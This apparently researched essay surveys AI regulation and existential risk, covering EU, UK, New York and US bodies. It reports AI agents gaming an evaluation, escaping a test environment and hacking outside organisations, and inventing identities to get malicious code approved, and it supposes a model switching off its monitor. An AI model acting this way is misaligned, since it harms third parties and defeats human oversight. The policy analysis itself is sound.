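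Licensing is harder still, because officials must decide in advance what counts as safe for a model with no fixed use and which updates need a new licence. If they exempt small updates, developers have a reason to describe large ones as small. *Upcoming AI regulations are likely to make for an unsafer world* predicts this and compares it to Boeing's presentation of the 737 MAX as a modest update of an older aircraft. Two of the new planes crashed, killing 346 people.

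By August 2024, the FDA had authorised 950 medical devices that use AI, and it has begun letting companies agree on a plan with it for future updates when they first apply. This approach works best when the device's purpose is clear. An AI regulator could use similar plans for routine changes and require a new review if a model did much better on tests of dangerous abilities, but it would still have to know which abilities to test.

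Scherer's worry about hiring experts has some support, because Guha and colleagues reported in 2023 that fewer than 1% of new AI PhDs went into government.

Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) offer a partial answer in *From Principles to Rules*. They accept that regulators know too little to write detailed rules, but think regulators are better at judging a company's safety practices than at inventing their own. The law could therefore begin with broad principles, such as a duty to make models safe and secure. Developers would decide how to comply, and regulators and outside experts would check the results closely. The rules would become more specific as knowledge improved.

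This approach would make better use of what developers know, but it depends on a regulator that can recognise a bad safety plan. A developer could also argue that a vague principle doesn't require a costly precaution. The approach is better suited to a regulator that can already refuse permission, as the FDA can. Without that power, officials might have to prove in court that a plan broke the principle.

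The lack of information is also partly a reason to create an authority, since the companies hold most of what is missing. Guha and colleagues suggested starting with incident reports and government oversight of private auditors, and California adopted incident reporting in SB 53. Incident reports help against existential risk only if smaller failures come first, and Weil's plan for punitive damages has the same weakness.

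Their doubts about the danger itself now look less convincing. They compared fears of AI-designed weapons to an earlier panic about amateur biologists, which had come to little, and showed that Wikipedia gave much the same leads on causing a pandemic as a chatbot had given students. But in May 2025 Anthropic put stricter safeguards on Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training make biological or similar weapons. OpenAI took similar precautions with a model two months later.

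Guha and colleagues also proposed tighter control of the laboratories that could produce biological weapons, and Anderljung and colleagues wanted companies that make DNA to screen their orders. These measures would help whatever happens with AI, but they would do nothing about a model that escapes human control without using biology.

### Leaving AI to existing agencies

Guha and colleagues warned against an AI "super-regulator" and expected it to cause disputes over authority. Many agencies already regulate AI, so a new one would have to take over some of their powers or coordinate with them. The paper's example was the Department of Homeland Security, which combined many existing agencies after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Some former officials of the department said it had made cooperation worse. Guha and colleagues thought giving existing agencies more authority would work sooner.

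This is a strong argument against putting all AI under one regulator, but a weaker one against an authority limited to frontier models. The agencies on Guha and colleagues' list regulate particular uses of AI, such as medical devices and hiring, so a frontier authority would overlap with them mainly after a model's release, when a hospital or bank started using it.

Using an existing agency might still be quicker than creating a new one, since it would already have offices, staff and legal powers. A frontier unit within such an agency could meet all five conditions if Congress gave it enough independence and the power to stop a developer. The main danger would be a conflict between promoting the technology and keeping it safe, as happened at the Atomic Energy Commission.

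### Licences as a barrier to entry

Many critics suspect that large companies want licences to keep out competitors. Licensing often has this effect in other industries. Guha and colleagues point to the high cost of bringing a new drug to market and report that lobbying by doctors makes a state more likely to license health workers. They note that 158 organisations lobbied on AI in 2022, up from 30 in 2017. Narayanan and Kapoor described the campaign for AI licences as regulatory capture already in progress.

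The companies' later actions don't fit this theory very well. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, although it was much weaker than the licensing agency Altman had requested. In May 2025 Altman told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before companies could release AI would be disastrous. Anthropic did conclude that the amended SB 1047's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks, and it later endorsed SB 53. The other companies may have wanted a licence they could help design, in which case the critics were right about their motives in 2023. But the leading companies as a group have not campaigned for a barrier to entry since then.

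The effect of licensing matters more than the motive behind it. Anderljung and colleagues suggested subsidies to help small companies comply, and a high threshold would exempt most of them. If a licence cost $20 million, it would double the cost of a $20 million model but add only 2% to the cost of a $1 billion model. If the rule applied only to models costing more than $100 million, the licence would add less than 20% to the cost of any model it covered. The barrier would then mainly affect companies about to join the leaders.

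Keeping such a company out would be bad for consumers but might reduce existential risk. In the race modelled by Han and colleagues, each extra developer made it more likely that someone would cut corners and win. Fewer developers would have less reason to rush and would be easier to inspect. But they might also become powerful enough to control the regulator, or to use AI to seize power themselves, which would be an existential catastrophe if it led to a permanent dictatorship.

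### Rules that get in the way of safety

The objections so far suggest that a regulator might fail to reduce existential risk, but some critics who take that risk seriously think a regulator would increase it. *Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk*, a 2023 post by a pseudonymous writer, describes four ways this could happen, each as a short story about a fictional agency or law. The writer meant the details as illustrations rather than forecasts, but strongly expected more than one of these patterns to appear if governments regulated AI heavily.

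In the first story, a safety researcher suspects that a new model has dangerous abilities. Her manager orders her to stop looking for them and fix a minor fault in face recognition, because the agency won't approve the model until that fault is fixed. Everyone at the company knows the rules are out of date, but the law requires the company to follow them and doesn't require her research.

Whether this would increase total risk depends on how developers respond. Suppose compliance takes 40 people, and a quarter of their work helps prevent extinction. A careful developer with 50 safety staff might move 40 of them to compliance without hiring anyone. Its useful effort would fall from the equivalent of 50 people to 20. A careless developer with 5 safety staff would have to hire 35 more, and its useful effort would rise from 5 to 10.

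The law would then reduce the industry's useful effort from 55 people to 30, but make the careless developer safer. That could still be worthwhile if the careless developer is the most likely source of disaster, but it would be terrible if everyone depends on the careful developer to discover how to control advanced AI. Principles of the kind Schuett and colleagues propose would reduce the damage, because the careful developer could count its own research towards compliance.

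The US government hasn't created an agency like the one in the story, so nobody knows how often this would happen. It is plausible given the politics of 2023, when the Blumenthal–Hawley framework combined dangerous models with deepfakes and jobs. SB 53 is evidence against this, since it is unlikely to divert many researchers to face recognition. It deals specifically with catastrophic risk and lets developers write their own safety plans.

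The second story is about a small research group that wants to study how AI models work internally. The agency refuses it computing power but approves requests from large AI companies and defence contractors, whose needs fit the official forms. A licence required only above 10²⁶ calculations would avoid most of this problem, since such research rarely needs that many. The problem would return if officials lowered the threshold because training had come to need fewer calculations.

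In the third, the United States bans most AI research out of fear. Researchers move abroad, and within four years AI is as advanced as before but in countries that care less about safety. The safety research Americans did in the meantime turns out to be useless, because they could only study weak systems. This is a better argument against a sudden national ban than against licensing. No country has tried such a ban, and DeepSeek caught up quickly even though the United States didn't have one. If Chinese companies are close behind anyway, strict American rules would gain less time than if the American lead were larger.

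The last story imagines that licences destroy free, open models, leaving three companies to produce more than half of everything made in the United States. Open models are still legal and widely used, and no law has given the leading companies a monopoly. A handful of companies dominate the frontier even without licensing, because training costs so much. A regulator could strengthen their position, but leaving the industry unregulated wouldn't necessarily weaken it.

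### Governments as a source of danger

In *AI Regulation is Unsafe*, the economics writer Maxwell Tabarrok (2024) made a broader case against government involvement, arguing that governments care too little about the future to reduce existential risk. Most of the people a catastrophe would harm live in other countries or have not been born, so they can't vote in the next election. Governments already leave large debts to future generations and subsidise fossil fuels, and Tabarrok saw no reason to expect better of them with AI.

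The point about other countries is weaker than the point about elections, because extinction would kill a government's own voters too. Even if the US government ignored everyone else, lowering the risk by one percentage point would save about 3.4 million Americans on average. But a president who expects the danger to arrive in ten years has little to gain electorally from paying for precautions now.

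A commenter under the essay objected that companies are even more short-sighted, since they care about next quarter's profits. Tabarrok replied that owners do care about the future, because it affects what their property is worth. A farmer about to retire won't ruin the soil, because that would lower the farm's price. This is true of soil, but the owners of an AI company can't lose more than their shares are worth. Shavell's argument about limited assets therefore applies to share prices as well as to lawsuits.

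Tabarrok's second concern was that governments would regulate civilian AI strictly while racing to build military AI, as they had done with nuclear power and nuclear weapons. He was right about the military demand. OpenAI dropped its general ban on military uses in January 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI.

The Pentagon adopted AI without any licensing agency, so refusing to create one wouldn't keep AI out of the military. A government can restrict companies, buy weapons, or do both. Military AI relies on research that companies do for commercial reasons, so rules that slowed the companies would probably slow the military too. The exception would be a law that exempted military projects, because those projects might then attract the researchers and chips that companies could no longer use.

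Tabarrok also warned that campaigners can't control a law once it passes. Environmentalists helped to pass the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires US agencies to study the effects of major projects. He complains that it now holds up wind and solar farms while some oil and gas projects are exempt. Other environmental laws have worked much better, including those that removed lead from petrol and phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, but officials could measure those pollutants. An AI licence could end up more like the National Environmental Policy Act because officials can't measure the chance of extinction.

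He was wrong to predict that no government would seriously consider regulating misalignment, meaning AI that pursues aims its developers never intended. SB 53, though weak, requires companies to assess catastrophic risks, including those from a model escaping its developer's control.

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, raised a more difficult objection in the comments. He thought rules strict enough to prevent extinction with high confidence had a significant chance of causing a different existential catastrophe, either through totalitarianism or because governments proved worse than companies at making AI safe. If he is right, people's support for such rules should depend on how likely they think extinction is without them.

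Suppose an authority would remove a fifth of the existing risk but add five percentage points of new risk.

| Risk without the authority | Risk removed | Risk added | Change in total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 16 points | 5 points | falls by 11 points |
| 10% | 2 points | 5 points | rises by 3 points |

Someone who thinks disaster is likely should accept the authority, while someone who thinks it fairly unlikely should refuse. Both could accept a weaker authority that removed a tenth of the risk and added only half a percentage point. Existential risk is therefore a reason to limit an authority's power, in addition to industry's objections. For example, if a court could overturn the authority's decisions, the authority might be slower to stop a dangerous model but also harder for a president to abuse.

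Daniel Kokotajlo, who had recently left OpenAI, largely agreed about the dangers of regulation. He had at times considered regulatory capture the most likely outcome, which made him question whether his own work on regulation was helpful. But he thought AI without regulation was even more dangerous, and compared regulation to surgery on a patient who will probably die without it.

He therefore wanted narrow rules that were hard to corrupt. At a minimum, developers would have to tell the public what their internal systems can do, so that nobody could build a very powerful AI in secret. They would also have to publish their reasons for believing those systems are safe, so that outside experts could find any mistakes. SB 53 requires large developers to publish safety plans, but their summaries of the risks from internal deployment go only to state officials.

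## The AI offices that already exist in Brussels, London and New York

The European Union has gone much further than California. Its AI Office in Brussels, part of the European Commission, can inspect the internals of a frontier model, and the Commission can keep a model off the European market. Britain's AI Security Institute in London tests many of the same models but has no legal power over them. New York has also created a frontier AI office, but the law behind it doesn't take effect until 1 January 2027.

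### The duties on developers in the EU

The EU's AI Act of 2024 mostly regulates uses of AI, such as hiring and credit scoring, but it has separate rules for general-purpose models. The strictest of these apply to models with "systemic risk", which roughly means a risk of large-scale harm across the EU. A model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, according to the compliance guide *GPAI models*. That is a tenth of California's threshold. A company using 10,000 chips, each doing 400 trillion useful calculations a second, would pass the EU threshold in about a month. The Commission can also add a model that took less computation to train but is just as capable, which partly answers the objection that thresholds go out of date as training becomes more efficient.

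The developer of such a model has four main duties, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* sets out:

- test the model by up-to-date methods, including deliberate attempts to make it misbehave;
- assess and reduce systemic risks, including those that come from developing the model;
- report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay;
- protect the model and the computers it runs on against hackers.

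The Commission published a Code of Practice in July 2025 that fills in the details. Developers who follow its safety chapter decide in advance how much risk they will accept, proceed with a model only if it stays within those limits, and send the AI Office a report on it, normally before release. This is close to a safety case, except that developers set their own limits and nobody has to approve the report.

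Signing the code is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign has to show the Commission in some other way that it complies with the AI Act. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed, according to Tech Policy Press' *Brussels gains new AI Act enforcement powers as autonomous AI tests regulators*. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta didn't sign any of it.

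The AI Act's rules cover some of the dangers relevant to existential risk. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists loss of control, biological weapons, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation among the risks that developers must address.

### What the AI Office can do

Developers have had these duties since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Less than two weeks before that date, it adopted *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets out how it would use its powers. Inspectors may ask for whatever access the developer's own employees have, including access to the source code, the model's weights (the numbers that training produced) and the computers that host the model. They may also make the developer switch off any logs of the inspectors' activity,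 which makes it harder for the developer to learn the tests and train its next model to pass them.

If the results are bad, the Commission can ask the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, under *Article 93* of the AI Act. In an emergency, it can keep a model off the market before opening a formal case if it has preliminary evidence that the developer has broken the Act.

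The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with revenue of $50 billion could pay up to $1.5 billion. That is about 1,500 times California's maximum, but the developer in the earlier example would still rather pay it than spend $20 billion on a precaution. Losing the European market would be worse, because a developer that earned a fifth of its $50 billion there would lose $10 billion in sales every year.

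In 2026 an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, weakened the EU AI Act by postponing its rules on high-risk uses of AI to December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI that serves as a safety component in products covered by other EU safety laws. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) notes that the law left the new enforcement powers alone. The law also strengthened the AI Office, which may now inspect companies on site and supervises products that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026).

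The office has few people for this work. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, told a member of the European Parliament that the office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in the AI safety unit (Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). In July, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put the unit at 36. If ten companies each released four major models a year, a staff of 40 could assign one person to each model for a year, provided they did nothing else. A panel of 60 independent experts helps them. The Digital Omnibus requires the Commission to provide adequate money and staff but doesn't specify a sum.

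The EU AI Office isn't independent. It is part of the European Commission, which also promotes European AI, and the office's new lead scientific adviser is supposed to support innovation and adoption as well as testing. The US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power, with poor results.

### The first enforcement cases

The office faced a test of its powers almost immediately. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment, reached the internet through an unknown software flaw and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Stan, the models were trying to cheat on the evaluation. Anthropic then disclosed that its Claude models had attacked three outside organisations during tests.

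*欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of OpenAI's incident from a company blog post. This is a poor start on the first condition, seeing the danger. Companies had had a duty to report for almost a year, but the Commission couldn't yet punish them for reporting late.

It has moved fairly quickly since then, at least for a regulator.

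| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 24 August | The AI Office sends its first formal requests for information to developers |
| 11 September | A Commission spokesman says it can recall models "in extreme cases" |
| 9 October | The expert panel holds a special meeting on loss of control |
| October | The office demands more information from OpenAI and Anthropic |
| Early December | The Commission is preparing formal investigations of both companies |

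The August requests went to many developers, and those with systemic-risk models had to answer extra questions (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). The October requests were about the hacking incidents. OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the office found these insufficient (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). A formal case could open in December or January. When *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on the plans on 6 December, the Commission would say only that it was still assessing the companies' replies.

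The cases may depend on how the AI Act defines a general-purpose model. The definition excludes models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market. Both incidents happened during tests, so some lawyers think the Act doesn't apply. People familiar with the Commission's plans think the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. There is some support for this view, because the duty to reduce risk expressly includes risk from development, and that would mean little if the Act didn't cover models before their release.

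The answer matters more for existential risk than the size of any fine. If the lawyers are right, the world's most powerful AI regulator has no authority over a new model until its developer decides to sell it, and a model that can break out of a test environment could do so before then.

### Whether the EU's rules keep products out of Europe

Opponents of the AI Act often point to AI products that reached Europe late. Most of the well-known delays came from other laws.

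| Product | Delay in the EU | Type of law |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | unavailable in Italy for about a month in 2023 | privacy |
| Google's Bard chatbot | arrived about two months after its launch in 180 other countries in 2023 | privacy |
| Meta's AI assistant | postponed in June 2024, launched in March 2025 | privacy |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | launched in April 2025, about five months after the United States | competition |

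In the first three cases, privacy regulators had objected or asked questions about how the companies used personal data. Apple blamed the Digital Markets Act, a competition law that makes the largest technology companies open their products to rivals.

All four delays also ended before the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models began. Companies might have held products back in anticipation, but OpenAI's release of its video generator Sora in December 2024 suggests otherwise. For more than two months, OpenAI withheld Sora from Britain, where the Act doesn't apply, as well as from the EU. Meta's refusal to offer some of its Llama models in the EU is harder to classify. The company blamed an unpredictable regulatory environment in general, although its main dispute at the time was about privacy.

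A better test came in August 2025, when the duties took effect. Five days later, OpenAI released GPT-5 in Europe as well as the United States. The European market was evidently worth the trouble of complying, which mostly meant writing down tests and precautions that the large developers already had.

So far, the AI Act seems to have delayed frontier models very little. This weakens the complaint that it slows innovation, but it is not evidence that the Act works. If developers can comply without changing their plans, the Act is probably not preventing many disasters. A stricter interpretation of the same rules could prevent more of them, though it could also place a greater burden on developers.

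### London: testing by invitation

The British government set up the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. In 2025 it had a budget of about £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, many more than the safety unit in Brussels. Its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Britain has managed to hire good experts despite Scherer's worry that private companies will outbid the government for them.

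The institute can't make a developer do anything, so it relies on voluntary agreements for access to models. Leading companies promised in November 2023 to let governments test their models before release, but five months later most had not let the institute do so. By the end of 2024, it had tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before their release.

In April 2026, the institute conducted one of its most important evaluations, testing Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities. The institute had the model attempt a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network. The model completed the attack in three of its ten attempts, and no earlier model had ever completed it.

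In another evaluation in 2026, the institute ran AI agents through a fictional cybersecurity exercise 122 times, according to Euronext's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents implicated in new security breaches*. In 10 of those runs, the agents took 19 unauthorised actions in total, some of which affected real people and organisations. Anthropic's agent was responsible for 17 and OpenAI's for two. In the worst case, an agent wrote malicious code and invented online identities to persuade a human to approve the code.

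About 8% of runs therefore went wrong, often enough to show up in a modest test. A rarer problem would probably have escaped notice. If an agent misbehaved in one run in 1,000, there would be only an 11% chance of it happening in a test of 122 runs. The episode also shows that testing can itself be dangerous, so any authority that tests frontier models will need to contain them at least as well as their developers do.

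Developers have changed their products because of the institute's work. In September 2025 OpenAI wrote that the institute had sent it more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse, some of which had led to fixes. Anthropic said it had redesigned part of its own safeguards because of an attack that government testers found. Such work seems to help. When the institute compared two models released six months apart, its experts took 10 minutes to find a general way around the first model's biological safeguards and more than seven hours to find one for the second. But they got past the safeguards of every system they tested.

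Britain planned to turn these voluntary agreements into law. In July 2024 the new Labour government promised legal requirements for the developers of the most powerful models. Ministers then postponed the bill, first to wait for the United States and later to include other issues such as copyright. More than two years after the promise, the institute still relied on the companies' cooperation.

### New York: reports without a veto

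In June 2025, New York legislators passed a version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that would have barred large developers from releasing any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul wanted something closer to California's SB 53, and the final version, which she signed in March 2026, has no such ban.

New York's law creates a regulator, which California's SB 53 does not. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which also supervises banks and insurers. The office can write rules to implement the law. Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations must report serious incidents to it within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California.

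Developers with annual revenue of at least $500 million must also send the office a summary of any catastrophic risks they have found in their internal use of models, either every three months or on another schedule they agree with the office. They must register before developing or operating a frontier model in New York, and together they pay for the office. This funding is less of a threat to the office's independence than the FDA's fees might be to the FDA's, because developers can't avoid the charge by withdrawing an application. The penalties are small, at up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

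The law defines an incident narrowly. If it had been in force during the attack on Hugging Face, which didn't injure anyone or come close to $1 billion in damage, OpenAI would have had to report the attack only if the models had deceived the company to get around its controls, in a way that showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Near misses like this are the warnings a regulator most needs. The office might be able to use its rule-making power to ask companies to report more.

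It might also not last. President Trump has ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws they consider too burdensome, and the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine expects the RAISE Act to be a prime target.

| | Brussels | London | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power over developers | demand changes, keep a model off the market, fine up to 3% of turnover | none | write reporting rules, with fines of up to $3 million |
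| Staff | over 140, about 40 of them on safety | more than 100 technical staff (2025) | office opens in 2027 |
| Money | from the Commission's budget | about £66 million a year (2025) | charges on large developers |
| Access to models | by right, at least after release | by agreement | none in the law |
| Record | information requests, two investigations in preparation | tests of unreleased models, some fixes by developers | none yet |

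### If a model proved dangerous

Suppose two weeks before a planned release, tests show that a new model can help an amateur make a deadly virus and sometimes switches off the software that monitors it. The developer thinks its safeguards are good enough and wants to go ahead.

The AI Office would learn about this from the developer's report if the developer had signed the Code of Practice and described the tests honestly. It could then demand access and, if it found evidence of a breach, keep the model out of Europe. Two weeks is very little time for a unit of 40 people, but the office could impose a temporary ban first and finish its evaluation later. The developer could still release the model in the United States, and if criminals there used it to make a virus, Europeans would catch it too. The threat of losing European sales might persuade the developer to delay the release everywhere,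 which is probably the most useful effect of the EU's power.

The British institute might know more than the Brussels office, because it might have tested the model itself. It could warn the developer, brief ministers or publish its results, but the developer would still decide whether to release the model. New York's office could punish the developer for lying about the risk, but it would have no clear power to stop the release if the developer admitted the risk.

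If the developer doesn't plan to release the model and instead uses it to write code and design its successor, the New York office would be the best informed of the three because of the quarterly summaries, though the information could arrive up to three months late. The London office would know only what the developer chose to share.

The European Commission explained in *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) that a model can count as being on the market when its developer builds it into a system and puts that system to use. Purely internal processes are exempt, unless the model poses systemic risk. A company that used such a model in its Paris office might therefore have to obey the EU's rules. But most frontier developers are American and use their models internally in the US, where the EU has no authority. None of the three offices could shut down a dangerous model running in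 a data centre in Texas.

### A research agency without regulatory powers

Some people think an office should not have such powers. In *Regulating Into the Void*, Kurtz (2024) considers whether Congress should create a federal agency to address two major threats from generative AI, existential catastrophe and "technological dislocation", the disruption that comes when machines take over human work. Kurtz asks whether existing agencies can deal with these threats, what a new agency would add and what it would cost. Kurtz concludes that Congress should create an independent research agency with no regulatory authority, which would address the threats that existing agencies don't, without disproportionate costs.

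There is a good argument for a research agency. Much of the case against a regulator is that officials know too little to write sensible rules, and a research agency would learn before anyone wrote rules. It couldn't delay a useful product or keep a small company out of the market. Companies would also have less reason to lobby it, and might show it more than they would show an inspector who could fine them.

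Britain's record supports the last point. In the spring of 2026 the EU was still trying to get access to Mythos, which Anthropic had offered only to selected organisations. Anthropic turned down a meeting with members of the European Parliament, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice, and a Commission spokesman said the EU would secure access, if needed, once its powers began in August (IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*). The British institute had already tested the model. It could not demand access, but its experts' findings were useful to Anthropic. Although the institute depends on the companies, it has published evidence of misbehaviour by both companies' agents.

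There is less evidence about what happens after a test. The known changes were repairs to safeguards, which cost a developer little and which it would usually want to make anyway. They don't show whether a developer would give up a profitable release on the institute's advice. Shavell's argument suggests that it often wouldn't. A research agency can inform developers about risks, but the developer in the earlier example already knew the risk and still skipped the precaution.

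Its findings could still influence people who do have power. Under current US law, punitive damages require proof of malice or recklessness, which would be much easier to find against a company that had ignored a written warning from a government laboratory. Legislators could also use the findings to write better laws, but Britain has had one of the world's best-informed AI institutes for three years and still has no law for frontier models. Having a respected institute may make it easier for a government to put off the harder decision of whether to regulate.

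The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air crashes in the United States, shows how an agency like Kurtz's could do better. It can't regulate airlines, but it can compel witnesses and companies to give evidence, and other bodies have adopted more than 80% of its recommendations. Congress could give an AI research agency the same right to information, so that it no longer relied on developers' goodwill. But the board's advice on aircraft has influence largely because another agency, the Federal Aviation Administration, can turn it into binding rules and ground planes that break them.

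## The US government's control of model releases in 2026

Congress has never given any agency the power to decide which AI models companies may release. But in June 2026 the Commerce Department took two of the most capable models off the market with a letter that gave their developer ninety minutes to comply. The Trump administration had promised to keep the government out of the AI industry's way, but Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* describes a series of interventions in particular companies, without clear rules.

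### The order of 2 June

In April Anthropic announced Mythos, the model that completed the British institute's simulated attack on a company's network. Officials drafted an executive order in response. President Trump was due to sign it on 21 May but changed his mind a few hours beforehand, reportedly because his former AI adviser David Sacks had raised concerns, according to the lobbying firm BGR's analysis, *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). On 2 June he signed a weaker version that gave the government up to 30 days to examine a new model, rather than the 90 in the draft.

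The White House's order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) told officials to develop a classified test of how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would use the test to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Officials also had to design a voluntary framework under which developers would let the government examine a covered model before releasing it to "trusted partners", such as companies that run power grids or banks. Developers and officials would choose these partners together.

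The order said that it did not authorise any mandatory licence or clearance. Just Security, a legal affairs site, pointed out that compulsory licensing would have needed either a new law or an existing one that the order didn't invoke.

Hacking is only one of the abilities that matter for existential risk. The review would not cover a model that could help design a biological virus, or that resisted shutdown, unless it was also good at hacking. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identified other gaps: developers could decline to take part, and the review might be too short to find the dangers.

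On 10 June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for something broader: "mandatory testing by a qualified third party" for four risks, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*. The risks were cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and AI that speeds up the other three by automating research.

### Ninety minutes to comply

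Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 the day before Amodei's appeal. They are the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has strong safeguards and was open to the public, while only a few trusted organisations could use Mythos 5, to defend computer systems.

The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June. It barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to either model without a licence, even if that person lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. Anthropic had ninety minutes to comply, according to Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026), a court filing by an advocacy group. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in that time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

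The legal basis was probably a 2018 law on export controls. It lets the department tell a company by private letter that a particular activity needs a licence. Just Security notes that officials had often used such letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Nobody had used one to withdraw an AI model. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog raises the question of whether a company has exported anything when someone abroad types a question and gets a reply. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, called the government's authority plausible but the facts unclear.

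The letter didn't explain the danger. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government had learned of a report by researchers at Amazon, who had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got it to find several software flaws. In one case, Fable had also written code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Many weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tried could write the exploit code.

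If Anthropic is right, the suspension denied attackers nothing they couldn't get elsewhere, including from a Chinese company that the Commerce Department has no authority over. Anthropic obviously had an interest in reaching this conclusion. But the comparison was easy to make, and Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) included a first version on the day the letter arrived. An office with a few good testers could have made the same comparison before sending the letter.

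### How the models came back

Anthropic and the government negotiated for two weeks. On 26 June officials let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and the public regained access to Fable on 1 July.

By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, though it also blocked more harmless requests. The company promised the government earlier access to its most advanced models, staff to work alongside official testers, and computing power for government research. According to Fortune (2026), Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote that the two weeks of work had ensured Fable's "alignment" with American interests, a standard that another developer could not test its own model against.

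OpenAI had meanwhile planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June. The government asked it to limit the release, this time without a letter, and OpenAI offered only a preview to a small group of trusted partners it had identified to officials. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* quotes an Axios report of 8 July that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch.

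The release of GPT-5.6 had been delayed by 12 days. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned that such limits could slow American innovation and help Chinese competitors, but delays of two or three weeks are too short to do much of either. The uncertainty could do more harm. A hospital or bank will hesitate to rely on a model that might be withdrawn within ninety minutes, and a developer can't plan for objections it can't predict. Anthropic argued that if officials withdrew every model with a similar weakness, nobody could release a new one, because no company knows how to build safeguards that can't be bypassed.

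### The unpublished framework

Officials finished the voluntary framework by its 1 August deadline. The White House would not disclose the framework's contents or say who had seen it, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026). One official told Axios that the contents being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

What is known about it comes mostly from news reports citing unnamed people briefed on White House meetings. Protect Democracy's filing collects the reports:

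- The framework covers models whose developers keep the weights private, if their advanced capabilities could threaten national security. It apparently doesn't define these terms clearly.
- It exempts models that anyone can download.
- During the 30-day review, the model would stay in a high-security environment that logs all access, and the developer's own employees would have only restricted use of it.
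- Officials from several parts of the administration would carry out the review, with no single office in charge.

It is reasonable to keep the exact tests secret, because a developer that knew them could train a model to pass them. EU inspectors can require a developer to switch off its logs for the same reason. The June order classified only the tests. The risk of developers training models to pass the tests doesn't justify hiding which models are covered or how a developer can object to a decision.

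Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that large companies have seen the framework, while most open-source developers have not. Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that no outsider knows whether the framework stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, the British institute could lose its access to unreleased American models.

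Protect Democracy sued on 1 September to obtain the text, the names of the participating companies and the legal basis, and reached an agreement with the government that month. But by early November, the White House's cyber office had declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. A separate order that would have created an industry-run regulator has stalled.

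### The government's own testers

The Commerce Department already tests frontier models through its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute. Anthropic and OpenAI have let it test their models before release since 2024, and many other leading developers agreed to do so in May 2026, according to the James Madison Institute, a think tank. The agreements are voluntary, and those with Anthropic and OpenAI don't require anyone to publish the results.

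CAISI's researchers tested Fable's safeguards before and after the June repair and, according to Anthropic, found both versions extraordinarily strong. This is awkward for the Commerce Department, which had withdrawn the model over a supposed weakness in the earlier version.

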